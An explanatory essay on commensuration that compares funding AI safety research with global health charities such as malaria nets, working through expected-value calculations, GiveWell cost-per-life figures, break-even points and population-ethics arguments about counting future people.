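# Commensuration: putting AI risk and global health on a common scale

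## What commensuration is

Commensuration is the comparison of different things by expressing them in one common metric. Suppose a donor with a million dollars to give has to choose between two requests. A charity wants to buy insecticide-treated nets, which hang over beds to keep off the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A research group wants to study how to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing a catastrophe. For each request, an analyst tells the donor how many lives the analyst expects the million dollars to save. If the donor accepts both numbers, they only have to see which is larger.

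Without those numbers, the two requests have little in common. Researchers have tested nets in randomised trials, the children at risk are alive now, and few steps separate a donation from its result. AI safety research would save lives only if its findings were right, developers acted on them, and a disaster would otherwise have happened. The people it protected might include nearly everyone alive and many not yet born. A donor could fairly call these different kinds of good, but expressing both in expected lives makes them look like different amounts of the same kind.

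The American sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens gave the standard definition of commensuration in 1998 as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Espeland still used it in *What's New with Numbers* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019), a review of research on quantification. Espeland and Stevens treated commensuration as a social process that turns differences of quality into differences of quantity. Somebody has to pick the unit, find or invent the conversion factors (the numbers that turn one kind of outcome into units of another), and persuade other people to accept the result.

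Putting things on a common scale changes how people think about them. According to the foreword *What Numbers Do*, people who know a number find it hard not to think in terms of quantity, and they usually take more to be better than less. Phone numbers and street addresses are exceptions, because people don't read them as amounts. Expected lives saved is an amount, so a donor who has figures for two grants can calculate how many times better one is than the other, add up the value of a whole portfolio, or work out how much cheaper the worse grant would have to become to match the better one. None of these calculations made sense when the grants were described only as "protects children from malaria" and "may help prevent an AI catastrophe".

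### Counting, classifying, ranking and pricing

Sociologists have not agreed on how commensuration differs from related concepts. In *The Sociology of Quantification*, a 2018 essay on eight books about numbers, Berman and Hirschman asked how quantification, classification and commensuration differ, and concluded that the field was still far from a common theoretical language. Lamont (2012), in *Toward a Comparative Sociology of Valuation and Evaluation*, lists commensuration, classification and standardisation as parts of judging worth, and warns that such parts are often entangled. The distinctions below are therefore provisional, but they are good enough for the donor's problem.

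Commensuration starts when somebody proposes a rate of exchange between different kinds of things. A census needs no such rate because everything in its total is of one kind. Once officials have decided who is a resident, each resident adds one to the total. The donor's two requests can't be added this way. The charity may accurately report that it handed out 300,000 nets, and the research group that it published four papers, but 300,004 is not a quantity of anything. Combining the two counts requires a rate at which papers and nets exchange.

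A list of diseases is a classification that puts malaria under one heading and measles under another. A doctor can use it without deciding how many cases of measles are as bad as one case of malaria. Classification usually comes first, though. Lamont points out that people have to place a thing in a category before they can see where it belongs in any hierarchy of worth. Grantmakers do this when they sort proposals into categories called cause areas, such as global health or AI safety. This sorting doesn't determine which cause area should get the next dollar.

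A league table can be made without a metric, since a panel of judges can put ten essays in order without saying how much better the first is than the second. But the league tables that sociologists have studied most closely do use one. *U.S. News & World Report*, an American magazine, ranks law schools by combining several measures in a formula, which is where the commensuration happens, and then ordering the schools by the result. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a published conversation (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Michael Sauder calls rankings a "clear example of commensuration". Espeland adds that the magazine used one algorithm for every school, although the schools had different missions and some were oriented toward public service.

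The order also discards information that the formula produced. Sauder suggests in the same conversation that a move of one place in the law school table means nothing, while a move of ten may mean something. The same caution applies to grants ranked by expected lives saved, because a reader who sees only the order can't tell whether the top grant beats the next one by a factor of a hundred or by less than the margin of error.

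A market price is commensuration too, with money as the metric. Buyers and sellers arrive at it by trading, and they need not agree on why the thing is worth what it costs. A donor can compare the costs of bed nets and AI research in dollars, since a net and a year of a researcher's time both have prices. But the results have no market price, because families who sleep under donated nets do not bid against the people whom AI research might protect. An analyst who wants an exchange rate between the results has to construct one, and the donor is entitled to ask how the analyst did it.

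### Expected value and the DALY

The construction relies on two tools much older than the dispute over AI, one for handling uncertainty and one for handling differences between harms.

Expected value is the average result of a gamble, weighted by probability. If a grant has several possible outcomes, the analyst multiplies the number of lives saved in each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products:

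expected lives saved = (p₁ × lives₁) + (p₂ × lives₂) + …

Suppose one hypothetical grant is certain to save 10 lives, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 lives and otherwise saves nobody. Both have an expected value of 10 lives, so a donor who goes by expected value alone should be indifferent between them, even though the second will almost certainly save nobody. Expected value thus puts near-certainties and long shots on one scale, which is necessary for comparing bed nets with AI research.

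The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, does a similar job for illness and early death. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. Health economists calculate it by adding two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with a condition × disability weight

The disability weight is a number between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. If a child dies at five and the reference life table allows another 80 years, the loss is 80 DALYs. A person who lives for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 loses 2 DALYs. So 40 such cases count as much as the one death, and anyone who uses the measure has accepted that rate, whether or not they have worked it out. The World Bank and the World Health Organization brought the DALY into wide use in the 1990s, and health planners now routinely use it to compare diseases.

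The two tools combine easily, because an analyst can multiply DALYs by probabilities just as well as lives, but the inputs have to come from elsewhere. Trials and health statistics provide much of the data for nets. For AI research, somebody has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant would reduce the chance, and the cost per life depends on those estimates.

### Who makes the comparison

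Most people who compare AI safety with global health in this way belong to or work close to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010. Its members try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. This aim leads them towards commensuration, because "the most good" has no clear meaning across causes unless the causes can be placed on a common scale, even a rough one.

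GiveWell is an American nonprofit that looks for charities that save or improve lives cheaply, publishes its cost-effectiveness models, and directs donors' money to the charities it recommends. It works mainly on health and poverty in low-income countries, and malaria nets have been among its best-known recommendations. It therefore has to compare health programmes with one another and with programmes that raise incomes, but not with AI research.

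Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, makes grants for both global health and AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has been among the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety. It can't spend the same dollar on both causes, so it has to take some view of their relative worth, even if nobody writes that view down as a ratio.

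AI safety grants fund technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, policy work, and the training of new researchers. Some of this work concerns harms from systems already in use. The comparison with malaria nets mostly involves work aimed at existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Effective altruists often begin one level above the single grant, with a test for choosing among cause areas. They judge each area by its importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), its tractability (how far extra effort would go towards solving it) and its neglectedness (how little money and work it already receives). Many people apply this as a loose checklist. It also has an exact form, in which the three become factors of a product:

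good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Suppose one field receives $4 billion a year and another $100 million. An extra million raises the larger field's resources by 0.025% and the smaller field's by 1%, which gives the smaller field a fortyfold advantage on neglectedness. The other two factors may offset this advantage. If the smaller field is small because nobody knows what to buy with the money, its tractability will be low, and the product of its three factors may be no higher than the larger field's.

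The case for AI safety under this test has rested on very high stakes and on a field that was tiny for a long time. Critics have mainly challenged its tractability. Global health, by contrast, has good evidence that money helps, but it already receives far more money. A donor who considers the three factors separately can find reasons to support either cause. One cause comes out ahead only when someone multiplies the factors, which turns the checklist into a common scale.

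### How commensuration varies

Espeland and Stevens pointed out in 1998 that commensuration varies in how explicit it is, how technically elaborate it is, and how institutionalised it is, meaning how far organisations have built it into their rules and routines. The comparison of AI safety with global health ranks differently on each of the three.

Commensuration can be very explicit. A grantmaker who funds nets and turns down an AI proposal has compared the two, but an outsider can learn little about the rate of exchange from that decision. A cross-cause model, meaning a quantitative model that scores grants from several cause areas in one unit, has to contain that rate. One cell of the spreadsheet may hold the probability of an AI catastrophe and another the share of that probability that a grant would remove, and a critic can dispute either. Berman and Hirschman observe, however, that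 the choices behind a number are easy to see while people are fighting to establish it, but tend to disappear from view once the number is settled and widely used. They suggest that how well the assumptions stay hidden may measure how far a project has succeeded. By that standard, the comparison of AI with health is at an early stage, because people still argue about its inputs.

Commensuration can be simple or technically elaborate. A person can run through the loose form of the importance, tractability and neglectedness test in an afternoon, while other methods use simulations with many uncertain inputs. A more elaborate method does not mean better evidence. The estimate for nets can draw on trials, while the estimate for AI research relies on judgement, however sophisticated the model. Mennicken and Espeland borrow the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "measures of measures" for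 figures that people build by aggregating other figures. Expected lives saved per dollar is one such figure. It may combine a trial result, a life table and an expert's guess, and readers can't see the guess in the total. Mennicken and Espeland note that such figures can sustain an ideal of precision without being precise themselves, and that they often circulate far from where they began.

The comparison is least developed as an institution. In their research on law school rankings, Espeland and Sauder learned that candidates for dean had to explain in job interviews what they would do about the rankings or the school's reputation, and associate deans told them of colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers. Donors comparing AI safety and global health face no such pressure. No law requires them to use the common scale, no public body sets the conversion factors, and a foundation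 that ignores the exercise suffers no penalty. The DALY is much better established, with official statistics and a large research community behind it, but it covers only the health side.

A number can have no effect when institutions are weak. Berman and Hirschman cite the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who followed a United Nations office that worked hard on human rights indicators and then failed to find an audience for them. They write that producing a number means little unless others can be convinced to use it. The audience that matters for cross-cause models is small, because a few large funders supply much of the philanthropic money for AI safety. If one of them adopts a model, the model can affect how a great deal of money is spent, even if it never becomes a public standard.

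Sociologists have many other cases to compare with this one. As late as 2008, Espeland and Stevens complained in *A Sociology of Quantification* that sociologists paid little attention to the spread of numbers. They proposed studying five things: the work that numbers require, reactivity (people changing their behaviour because they are being measured), the power of numbers to set norms, their authority across many uses, and their aesthetic appeal. The literature has grown quickly since then, and the 2019 review by Mennicken and Espeland covers work on administration, democratic rule, economics and personal life. They advise against a single theory of what quantification does because, they argue, its formality, its level of abstraction and the political work that goes into it vary too much from place to place.

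In the conversation with Ossandón, Espeland said that her earlier work with Sauder on reactivity had underplayed how far numbers help to produce what people then measure. Her remark applies better to AI safety than to malaria. Health workers recorded malaria deaths long before anyone calculated the cost of averting one, but nobody could look up or argue about "expected lives saved by AI research" until analysts began to estimate it.

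## How a grant becomes expected lives saved

GiveWell and analysts of AI safety work both estimate a number of lives saved. GiveWell starts with the deaths that already happen every year and works out how many of them a programme prevents, while AI safety analysts have to start with a disaster that has never happened.

### Malaria medicine in Nigeria

Seasonal malaria chemoprevention means giving young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the months when infections peak. A charity called Malaria Consortium delivers it in Nigeria, and GiveWell (2024) used that programme to explain how $3,000 can save one life. The calculation has six steps:

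| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Courses delivered | $3,000 ÷ $1.37 per course | 2,189 courses |
| Children protected for a season | 2,189 ÷ 4.4 courses per child | 498 children |
| Malaria deaths expected in a year without the medicine | Local death rates, applied to these children and to older children who benefit indirectly | 4.1 deaths |
| Deaths that fall in the malaria season | 4.1 × 70% | 2.9 deaths |
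| Deaths the medicine prevents | 2.9 × 46% | 1.3 deaths |
| Deaths prevented after other funders react | 1.3, less about a quarter | 1.0 death |

Protecting one child for a season costs about $7, but saving a life costs hundreds of times as much because nearly all of the 498 children would have survived the year anyway. Nobody can tell in advance which of them would have died, so the donor has to pay for all of them.

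These inputs vary in quality. The charity knows what a course costs. The 46% comes from academic studies, but *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2018), GiveWell's review of the medicine, notes that seven randomised trials found fewer malaria cases and were too small to detect an effect on deaths from all causes. The reduction in deaths is therefore partly inferred from the reduction in cases. The 2024 version of the review lists further doubts, including drug resistance and an observational study of large-scale programmes that found smaller effects than the trials had. GiveWell calls the 70% a rough estimate. The last step is a judgement about what other donors will do when they see that somebody has already paid.

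### The current cost per life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These are averages for money that GiveWell directed to the four charities in 2022–2024.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), its largest grant so far. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, which works out at about $4,100 each. The money will pay for 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million, because without it the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent some $115 million on buying and delivering nets itself. The Global Fund will now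 spend that money on delivery. Each additional net costs about $6, and it takes nearly 700 of them to avert one death.

To calculate the death rate, GiveWell first averaged three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before they turn five (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) to get 8.4%. It then estimated that malaria directly causes 35.5% of those deaths and contributes to another 0.569 deaths for each direct one, for a total of about 56%. GiveWell thinks this share could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction.

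GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* draws on a systematic review of studies from several countries to estimate the effect of nets. GiveWell's analysts concluded that a year of effective protection lowers a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place. They then checked this estimate against a Congolese household survey by comparing children born just before a net campaign with children born just after one. Mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign, close to the fall of up to about 14% that GiveWell's model implies. But GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives a confidence interval for that result that includes zero (p = 0.107). The evidence was stronger when the analysts tested all the groups born after a campaign together (p = 0.021).

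GiveWell scores grants as multiples of a benchmark, which it defines as the good done by giving cash to people in poverty in low-income countries. Its best guess for the DRC grant is 16 times the benchmark. When its analysts varied the inputs, the middle half of the results ran from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If all of that spread came from uncertainty about deaths averted, the cost per life saved would run from about $3,200 to $12,200. Health estimates are therefore also uncertain, but the range is narrow enough for a donor to use. GiveWell (2017) also considers an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence, because it thinks cost-effectiveness estimates have too many limitations to be the only basis for a grant.

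In early 2025 the US government froze payments for foreign aid and terminated many projects. Such cuts can make it cheaper for the remaining donors to save a life, because they leave good programmes in need of funding. In the forum post *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, a newcomer quoted Gates as telling an interviewer in May 2025 that his foundation normally saved lives for $2,000 or $3,000 and was now doing so for less. The newcomer guessed that the cuts were the reason. GiveWell hasn't published a figure that would confirm this. In 2025 it made 25 grants worth about $53 million to meet needs the cuts created, but its account of its response contains no revised cost per life. Some of the damage was also delayed. In April 2025 GiveWell reported in *New podcast episode* that the US government had reinstated more than 80% of malaria programming, at least for the time being.

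GiveWell has since announced a change in the other direction. In 2026 it lowered its funding threshold from 8 to 6 times the benchmark because it expected to have more money. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving warned other donors that an extra dollar given through GiveWell would now do less good than in the past couple of years.

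### The chain for AI safety

No register records deaths from the kind of AI catastrophe that these grants aim to prevent. An analyst who counts only people now alive, and who takes a catastrophe to mean that all of them die, multiplies three factors:

expected lives saved = people alive × probability of catastrophe × share of that probability the grant removes

National statisticians count the people alive, at least approximately. The total is a little over 8 billion, and a 1% error would not change any decision here. Analysts who also count future people use a far larger number.

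Forecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary widely. Hazem (2026) collected several of them in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues (2023) reported, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting real events) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while specialists gave it 3%. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and got a median of 5% and a mean of about 9%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, estimated in 2022 that an AI catastrophe this century had a 25% chance, and one of its members wrote in May 2026 that the group's current forecasts would probably be close to that. Only that informal remark takes account of recent AI systems. Samotsvety's "catastrophe" may also include outcomes that some people survive, in which case 25% is too high for this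 formula.

The last factor, how much the research reduces the risk, is a guess. Researchers can estimate what a malaria medicine does by comparing children who took it with children who did not, but they can't compare worlds that funded a piece of AI research with worlds that didn't. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, looked for a measurement of how much safety research reduces the risk, found none, and wrote that he would have to make up the number for now.

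The share also has to account for several factors that GiveWell treats separately. If another donor would have funded the same research, the grant removes less of the risk than the research does. If developers ignore the findings, the grant removes none. If the work speeds up the development of dangerous systems, the share is negative.

### A worked example and the break-even point

The following grant is purely illustrative. Suppose that 8.2 billion people are alive, that the probability of a catastrophe that kills them all is 5%, and that a $100 million research programme removes one ten-thousandth of that probability:

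8,200,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 41,000 expected lives

$100,000,000 ÷ 41,000 ≈ $2,400 per life

If health programmes save a life for $5,000, the same $100 million would save 20,000 people, so the AI programme comes out about twice as good. But if the AI programme removes only one hundred-thousandth of the risk, it saves 4,100 expected lives at about $24,000 each, and health comes out nearly five times as good. The two are equal when the AI programme removes about one part in 20,500 of the risk, and nobody has a way to measure whether a programme removes more or less than that.

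The 41,000 lives saved is an average, because the programme has a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. By contrast, a donor to health programmes can expect to save about 20,000 people.

A donor can avoid guessing the share by asking what it would have to be. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on health saves 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to lower the probability of extinction by

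200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000024, or 0.0024 percentage points.

A fall of 0.0024 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe saves the same number of expected lives whatever the initial probability was. But the initial probability matters for judging how hard that fall would be to achieve. If the risk is 5%, $1 billion has to remove one part in 2,050 of it. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it has to remove one part in 156, and with Samotsvety's 25%, one part in 10,250.

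The choice of health charity hardly matters by comparison. As the cost per life saved rises from $3,500 to $5,500, which is GiveWell's range, the break-even point falls only from 0.0035 to 0.0022 percentage points.

This bar is low because the world's population is large, which is not evidence of what research achieves. Still, a billion dollars is a lot of money for a small field, and people who favour AI safety can fairly say that it seems odd to be confident it would achieve less than a few thousandths of a percentage point. But someone who finds one part in 2,050 plausible may well have said the same about one part in 20,000, since few people have a feel for the difference. People also disagree about whether to mark down estimates with so little evidence behind them.

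### Published estimates for AI safety work

Most public attempts at this calculation estimate what a researcher achieves and leave the donor to work out what a dollar achieves. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, is a good example because its author shows every input. The author spent a couple of hours on it and describes it as a rough sketch. It has a deliberately low case and a best guess, which the author calls the median:

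| Input | Low case | Median case |
|---|---|---|
| Years until extinction | 30 | 10 |
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | About 500 billion |
| Chance that the field's research works | 1% | 50% |
| Cut in the risk if it works | 1% | 5% |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of research | 20 | 5 |
| Years of life saved per researcher per year | About 40 | About 1 million |

The low case covers only people now alive. The author assumes that 8.3 billion people would each live another 40 years, so extinction in 30 years would take ten years from each of them, or 83 billion years in total. Multiplying that by 1% and again by 1% leaves 8.3 million years, or 830 for each researcher over 20 years. That is about 40 years of life for each year of work, which the author counts as one life. In the median case, a researcher saves a life roughly every five minutes.

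The two answers differ by a factor of about 25,000. The largest part of the gap comes from the two guesses about whether the research works and how much it helps. Multiplied together, they give 0.01% in the low case and 2.5% in the median case, a 250-fold difference. The median case also includes future births, but they account for only about a sixth of the years at stake. The author acknowledged in the comments that the numbers have "gigantic error bars".

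The calculation also leaves out the baseline probability of extinction. It treats extinction as certain in 30 years or in 10 unless research prevents it. If the cuts of 1% and 5% are meant as percentage points, this omission doesn't affect the results. If they are meant as relative reductions in a 5% risk, both results are 20 times too high.

The author compares the low case with a donor who gives £3,000 a year and saves 1.2 lives, and finds a year of research only slightly worse. That may be the right comparison for somebody choosing a career, but a funder also has to pay the researcher. At an illustrative $150,000 per year of research, the low case costs $150,000 per life saved and the median case costs $6. The low case therefore costs 30 times as much per life as global health at $5,000, while the median case costs less than 1/800 as much.

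Hazem's calculation is more elaborate and has fared less well. He wanted a conservative estimate of how much a new safety researcher would have to donate to GiveWell's charities each year to do as much good as their research would. He assumed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, and a 5% cut in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles. He also assumed that only 30% of the researcher's contribution would be additional, because somebody else might have filled the job. These assumptions gave an estimate of $5.1 million a year.

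That answer counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. The result is proportional to the number of people, so counting only the 8.2 billion now alive would reduce it to roughly $460,000 a year. In May 2026, the Samotsvety member pointed out that the group's figure was 25%, not the 0.75% Hazem had attributed to it. Using 25% would raise the result for people now alive about 33-fold, to roughly $15 million a year. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and thought he had probably failed to check that one. He added a correction, left the rest of the post unchanged, and warned that other numbers might be wrong too.

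He also adjusted the global health side of the comparison for AI, raising GiveWell's cost per life, which he took as $4,000, to about $5,400. He argued that if advanced AI arrives soon and goes well, it will end extreme poverty and malaria within a few years, so a child whom a donor saves today might have survived anyway. If it goes badly, the child dies a few years later. A donor who expects advanced AI soon therefore has to discount the value of bed nets as well as estimate the value of the research.

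Readers of the post objected that safety work might have a negative effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, commented that the hard part is making sure one's impact is positive at all. Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Hazem suggested a simple model in which doubling the research has a 90% chance of cutting the risk by 10% and a 10% chance of raising it by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected cut and the expected number of lives saved would both be zero, however large the population or the risk. The research organisation Rethink Priorities includes a chance of harm in its cross-cause model.

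### Marginal and average cost-effectiveness

Average cost-effectiveness is everything a field achieves divided by everything it spends. Marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar achieves. A donor deciding where to give needs the marginal figure, which is usually lower because funders tend to take the best opportunities first.

GiveWell's average grant can be much more cost-effective than the grants that extra money would fund. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that scored at least 8 times its benchmark, and it estimated that its grants averaged about 16 times. GiveWell says it sets the threshold where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, so extra money mostly funds grants near the threshold, which is now 6 times the benchmark. If the DRC grant scores 16 and saves a life for about $4,100, a grant that scores 6 and has the same mix of benefits saves one for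 about $11,000. At that price, the break-even point for $1 billion of AI safety spending drops from 0.0024 to 0.0011 percentage points. Using GiveWell's average cost per life may therefore overstate the health benefits of the next dollar by a factor of about two.

The same mistake can make AI safety work look more effective than it is. The LessWrong author divided the effect of the whole field by the number of people in it, which gives the average effect per person. A commenter had already objected to that method when Taylor (2022) used it in *Expected Impact of a Career in AI Safety under Different Opinions*. The commenter wrote that the chance that 500 researchers avert a disaster is probably much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 researchers have a 6% chance of success and 1,000 have an 8% chance. The average for the larger group is 0.008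 percentage points per researcher, but the 500 who joined later added only 0.004 each.

Hazem's doubling rule allows for this. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years cuts the risk by 5%, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000, so one more year of work cuts the risk by about a tenth as much in the larger field. He put the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. With a 5% risk and 8.2 billion people, one more average researcher-year would then save about 2,000 expected lives, before allowing for the chance that somebody else would have done the same work. At $150,000 a year, the researcher needs to save about 14 to match a health grant at $11,000 per life. The two would be equal if doubling all safety research cut the risk by 0.035%. Hazem's 5% cut is more than 100 times that, and he took it from the low end of a range that a commenter had suggested under Taylor's post.

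## What counts as one life saved

GiveWell estimates that its grant for nets in the DRC will avert 67,000 deaths in a measured population, meaning that about that many real people would die without the nets.

Economists who study safety rules often count statistical lives. If a rule lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, it saves one statistical life. Health economists often count life-years instead, so saving a child counts for more than saving a 70-year-old. Some philosophers count future lives, meaning the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives. Preventing extinction would allow these people to be born, rather than save them from death.

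A spreadsheet can list any of these as "lives saved". The choice of definition matters little when a donor compares two malaria programmes, but it can determine which option comes out ahead when the donor compares malaria with AI.

### The size of the future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill argue that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They compare AI safety directly with mosquito nets. They assume that saving a life with nets costs about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

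Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance over the coming century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the cases that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. They consider this estimate conservative, though they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety work. This reduction is less than half of the 0.0024 percentage points that $1 billion of AI safety spending would need to achieve to match health charities that save a life for $5,000, if only people now alive count.

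They then multiply the reduction by the expected number of future people, for which they offer three estimates. The "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. It assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with 10 billion lives in each century. The "low" estimate of 10¹⁸ and the main estimate of 10²⁴ allow for the possibility that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds come to exist.

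The table repeats their division and adds a row for the 8.2 billion people alive now. In every row, $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000.

| People counted | Lives saved by $1 billion | Lives saved by $100 | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 10¹⁹ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as good |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 10¹³ | 1 million | 40 million times as good |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 1 billion | 100 | 4,000 times as good |
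| 8.2 billion (alive now) | 82,000 | 0.0082 | A third as good |

The rows differ only in the population counted, and that alone reverses the result. AI safety and nets come out equal at 25 billion people. If 10 billion people are born each century, everyone alive now plus everyone born in the next two centuries exceeds that number. So on these assumptions, favouring AI safety requires counting people who don't exist yet, but not believing in space settlement.

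The two larger estimates depend on very small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there would be 10²⁷ future lives if humanity filled the solar system, so a one-in-a-billion chance of that is enough for the low estimate of 10¹⁸. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million gets a number 1,000 times larger, and few people could explain why they believe one and not the other. Greaves and MacAskill recognise this problem and include the restricted estimate so that their case doesn't rest entirely on such scenarios.

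On the restricted estimate, though, AI safety is the only one of their examples that still saves more lives per dollar than nets. Spending $100 on pandemic preparedness saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than the 0.025 for nets, and $100 on detecting the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003. The data are best for asteroid detection and weakest for AI safety, whose lead depends on the two assumptions about risk and tractability. Greaves and MacAskill show that if the risk were only 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of it, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, fewer than nets. They call that combination unreasonable but accept that other people dispute this.

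### People who might never exist

Greaves and MacAskill start from the total view of population, on which the world is better the more welfare it contains. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world, just as giving an existing person more happy years does. If that is right, extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive and also because it prevents far more people from ever living.

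Many people reject the second part. On a person-affecting view, an act is better only if it is better for someone who exists anyway. Deaths in a catastrophe count because they make existing people worse off, but people who are never born don't count, since they don't exist to be worse off. A donor with this view should use the last row of the table and, on these assumptions, buy nets. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the far-future benefits of preventing extinction may exceed those of nets only if one accepts a controversial view about population.

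They reply that an AI catastrophe need not be an extinction. An AI system might take power and spread through space in pursuit of its own goals, with an enormous workforce of digital minds. Or a dictator might use AI to impose an ideology that lasts as long as civilisation does. A vast population would then exist whether or not anyone funded safety research, but the research would affect how well their lives went. On most theories of population, it is good to make future lives better if they will exist anyway.

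This reply works only for some catastrophes, and it changes the unit. The $100 now slightly raises the expected quality of a very large number of lives rather than saving 100 lives, and Greaves and MacAskill treat the two as equally valuable. On the strictest person-affecting views, the two futures can't be compared at all if funding the research changes who is born. Greaves and MacAskill find that implausible. But a donor with a less strict person-affecting view still has to believe that an AI-controlled future would contain many conscious beings, which is much harder to establish than the number of people alive in 2026.

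The calculation also depends on counting future lives as much as present ones, however distant they are. Suppose 100 million people are born every year for a million years, which gives the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. If a donor discounts each life by 1% for every year until it begins, those lives count as only about 10 billion. Adding the 8 billion people alive now gives 18 billion, which is below the break-even point of 25 billion. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. They reject such discounting, as nearly all moral philosophers do, but in a survey they cite, only 38% of economists who specialise in discounting agreed with them.

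Greaves and MacAskill leave out the long-run effects of the nets. A child who survives malaria may have children and grandchildren, so nets probably affect the number of future people too. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, dispute the usual argument that the long-run effects of extinction make preventing it uniquely cost-effective. They conclude that it is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

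### Counting only people alive now

Restricting the count to living people doesn't always favour health. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on an effective altruism forum, makes that restriction and finds that AI safety saves a life for $375, against $4,500 for global health. The author assumed a 10% risk of catastrophe and supposed that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove one hundredth of it:

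$3,000,000,000 ÷ (8,000,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life

Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions give about $12,200 per life when only living people count. The forum post's figure is lower almost entirely because, in the post, $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.033 percentage points, 33 times as much as Greaves and MacAskill assume.

The post's author treated AI safety and global health as approximately equal, rather than concluding that AI safety wins, because estimates this rough can easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. The author argued that anyone who gives existential risk a much higher priority probably does so because they care about future people. A commenter guessed that an extra donation now does between a tenth and a hundredth as much good as the first billion dollars did. That would raise the $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, which would probably put global health ahead.

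Another commenter pointed out that the people now alive will die and be replaced over the century. If a catastrophe comes in 2090, most of today's 8.2 billion people will already have died of something else, and a donor who cares only about them should count only those still alive then. The date of the catastrophe therefore matters a good deal on a person-affecting view but hardly at all on the total view, which counts future people too and so places almost all of the loss in later centuries.

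### Years instead of lives

Counting life-years instead of lives slightly favours bed nets at first. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a child saved from malaria lives for another 60, saving that child counts for one and a half times as much as saving an average victim of an AI catastrophe.

The effect is much larger if AI could lengthen life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people and asks whether building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would add to their years. He supposes that without it people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x, the launch raises life expectancy when

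(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

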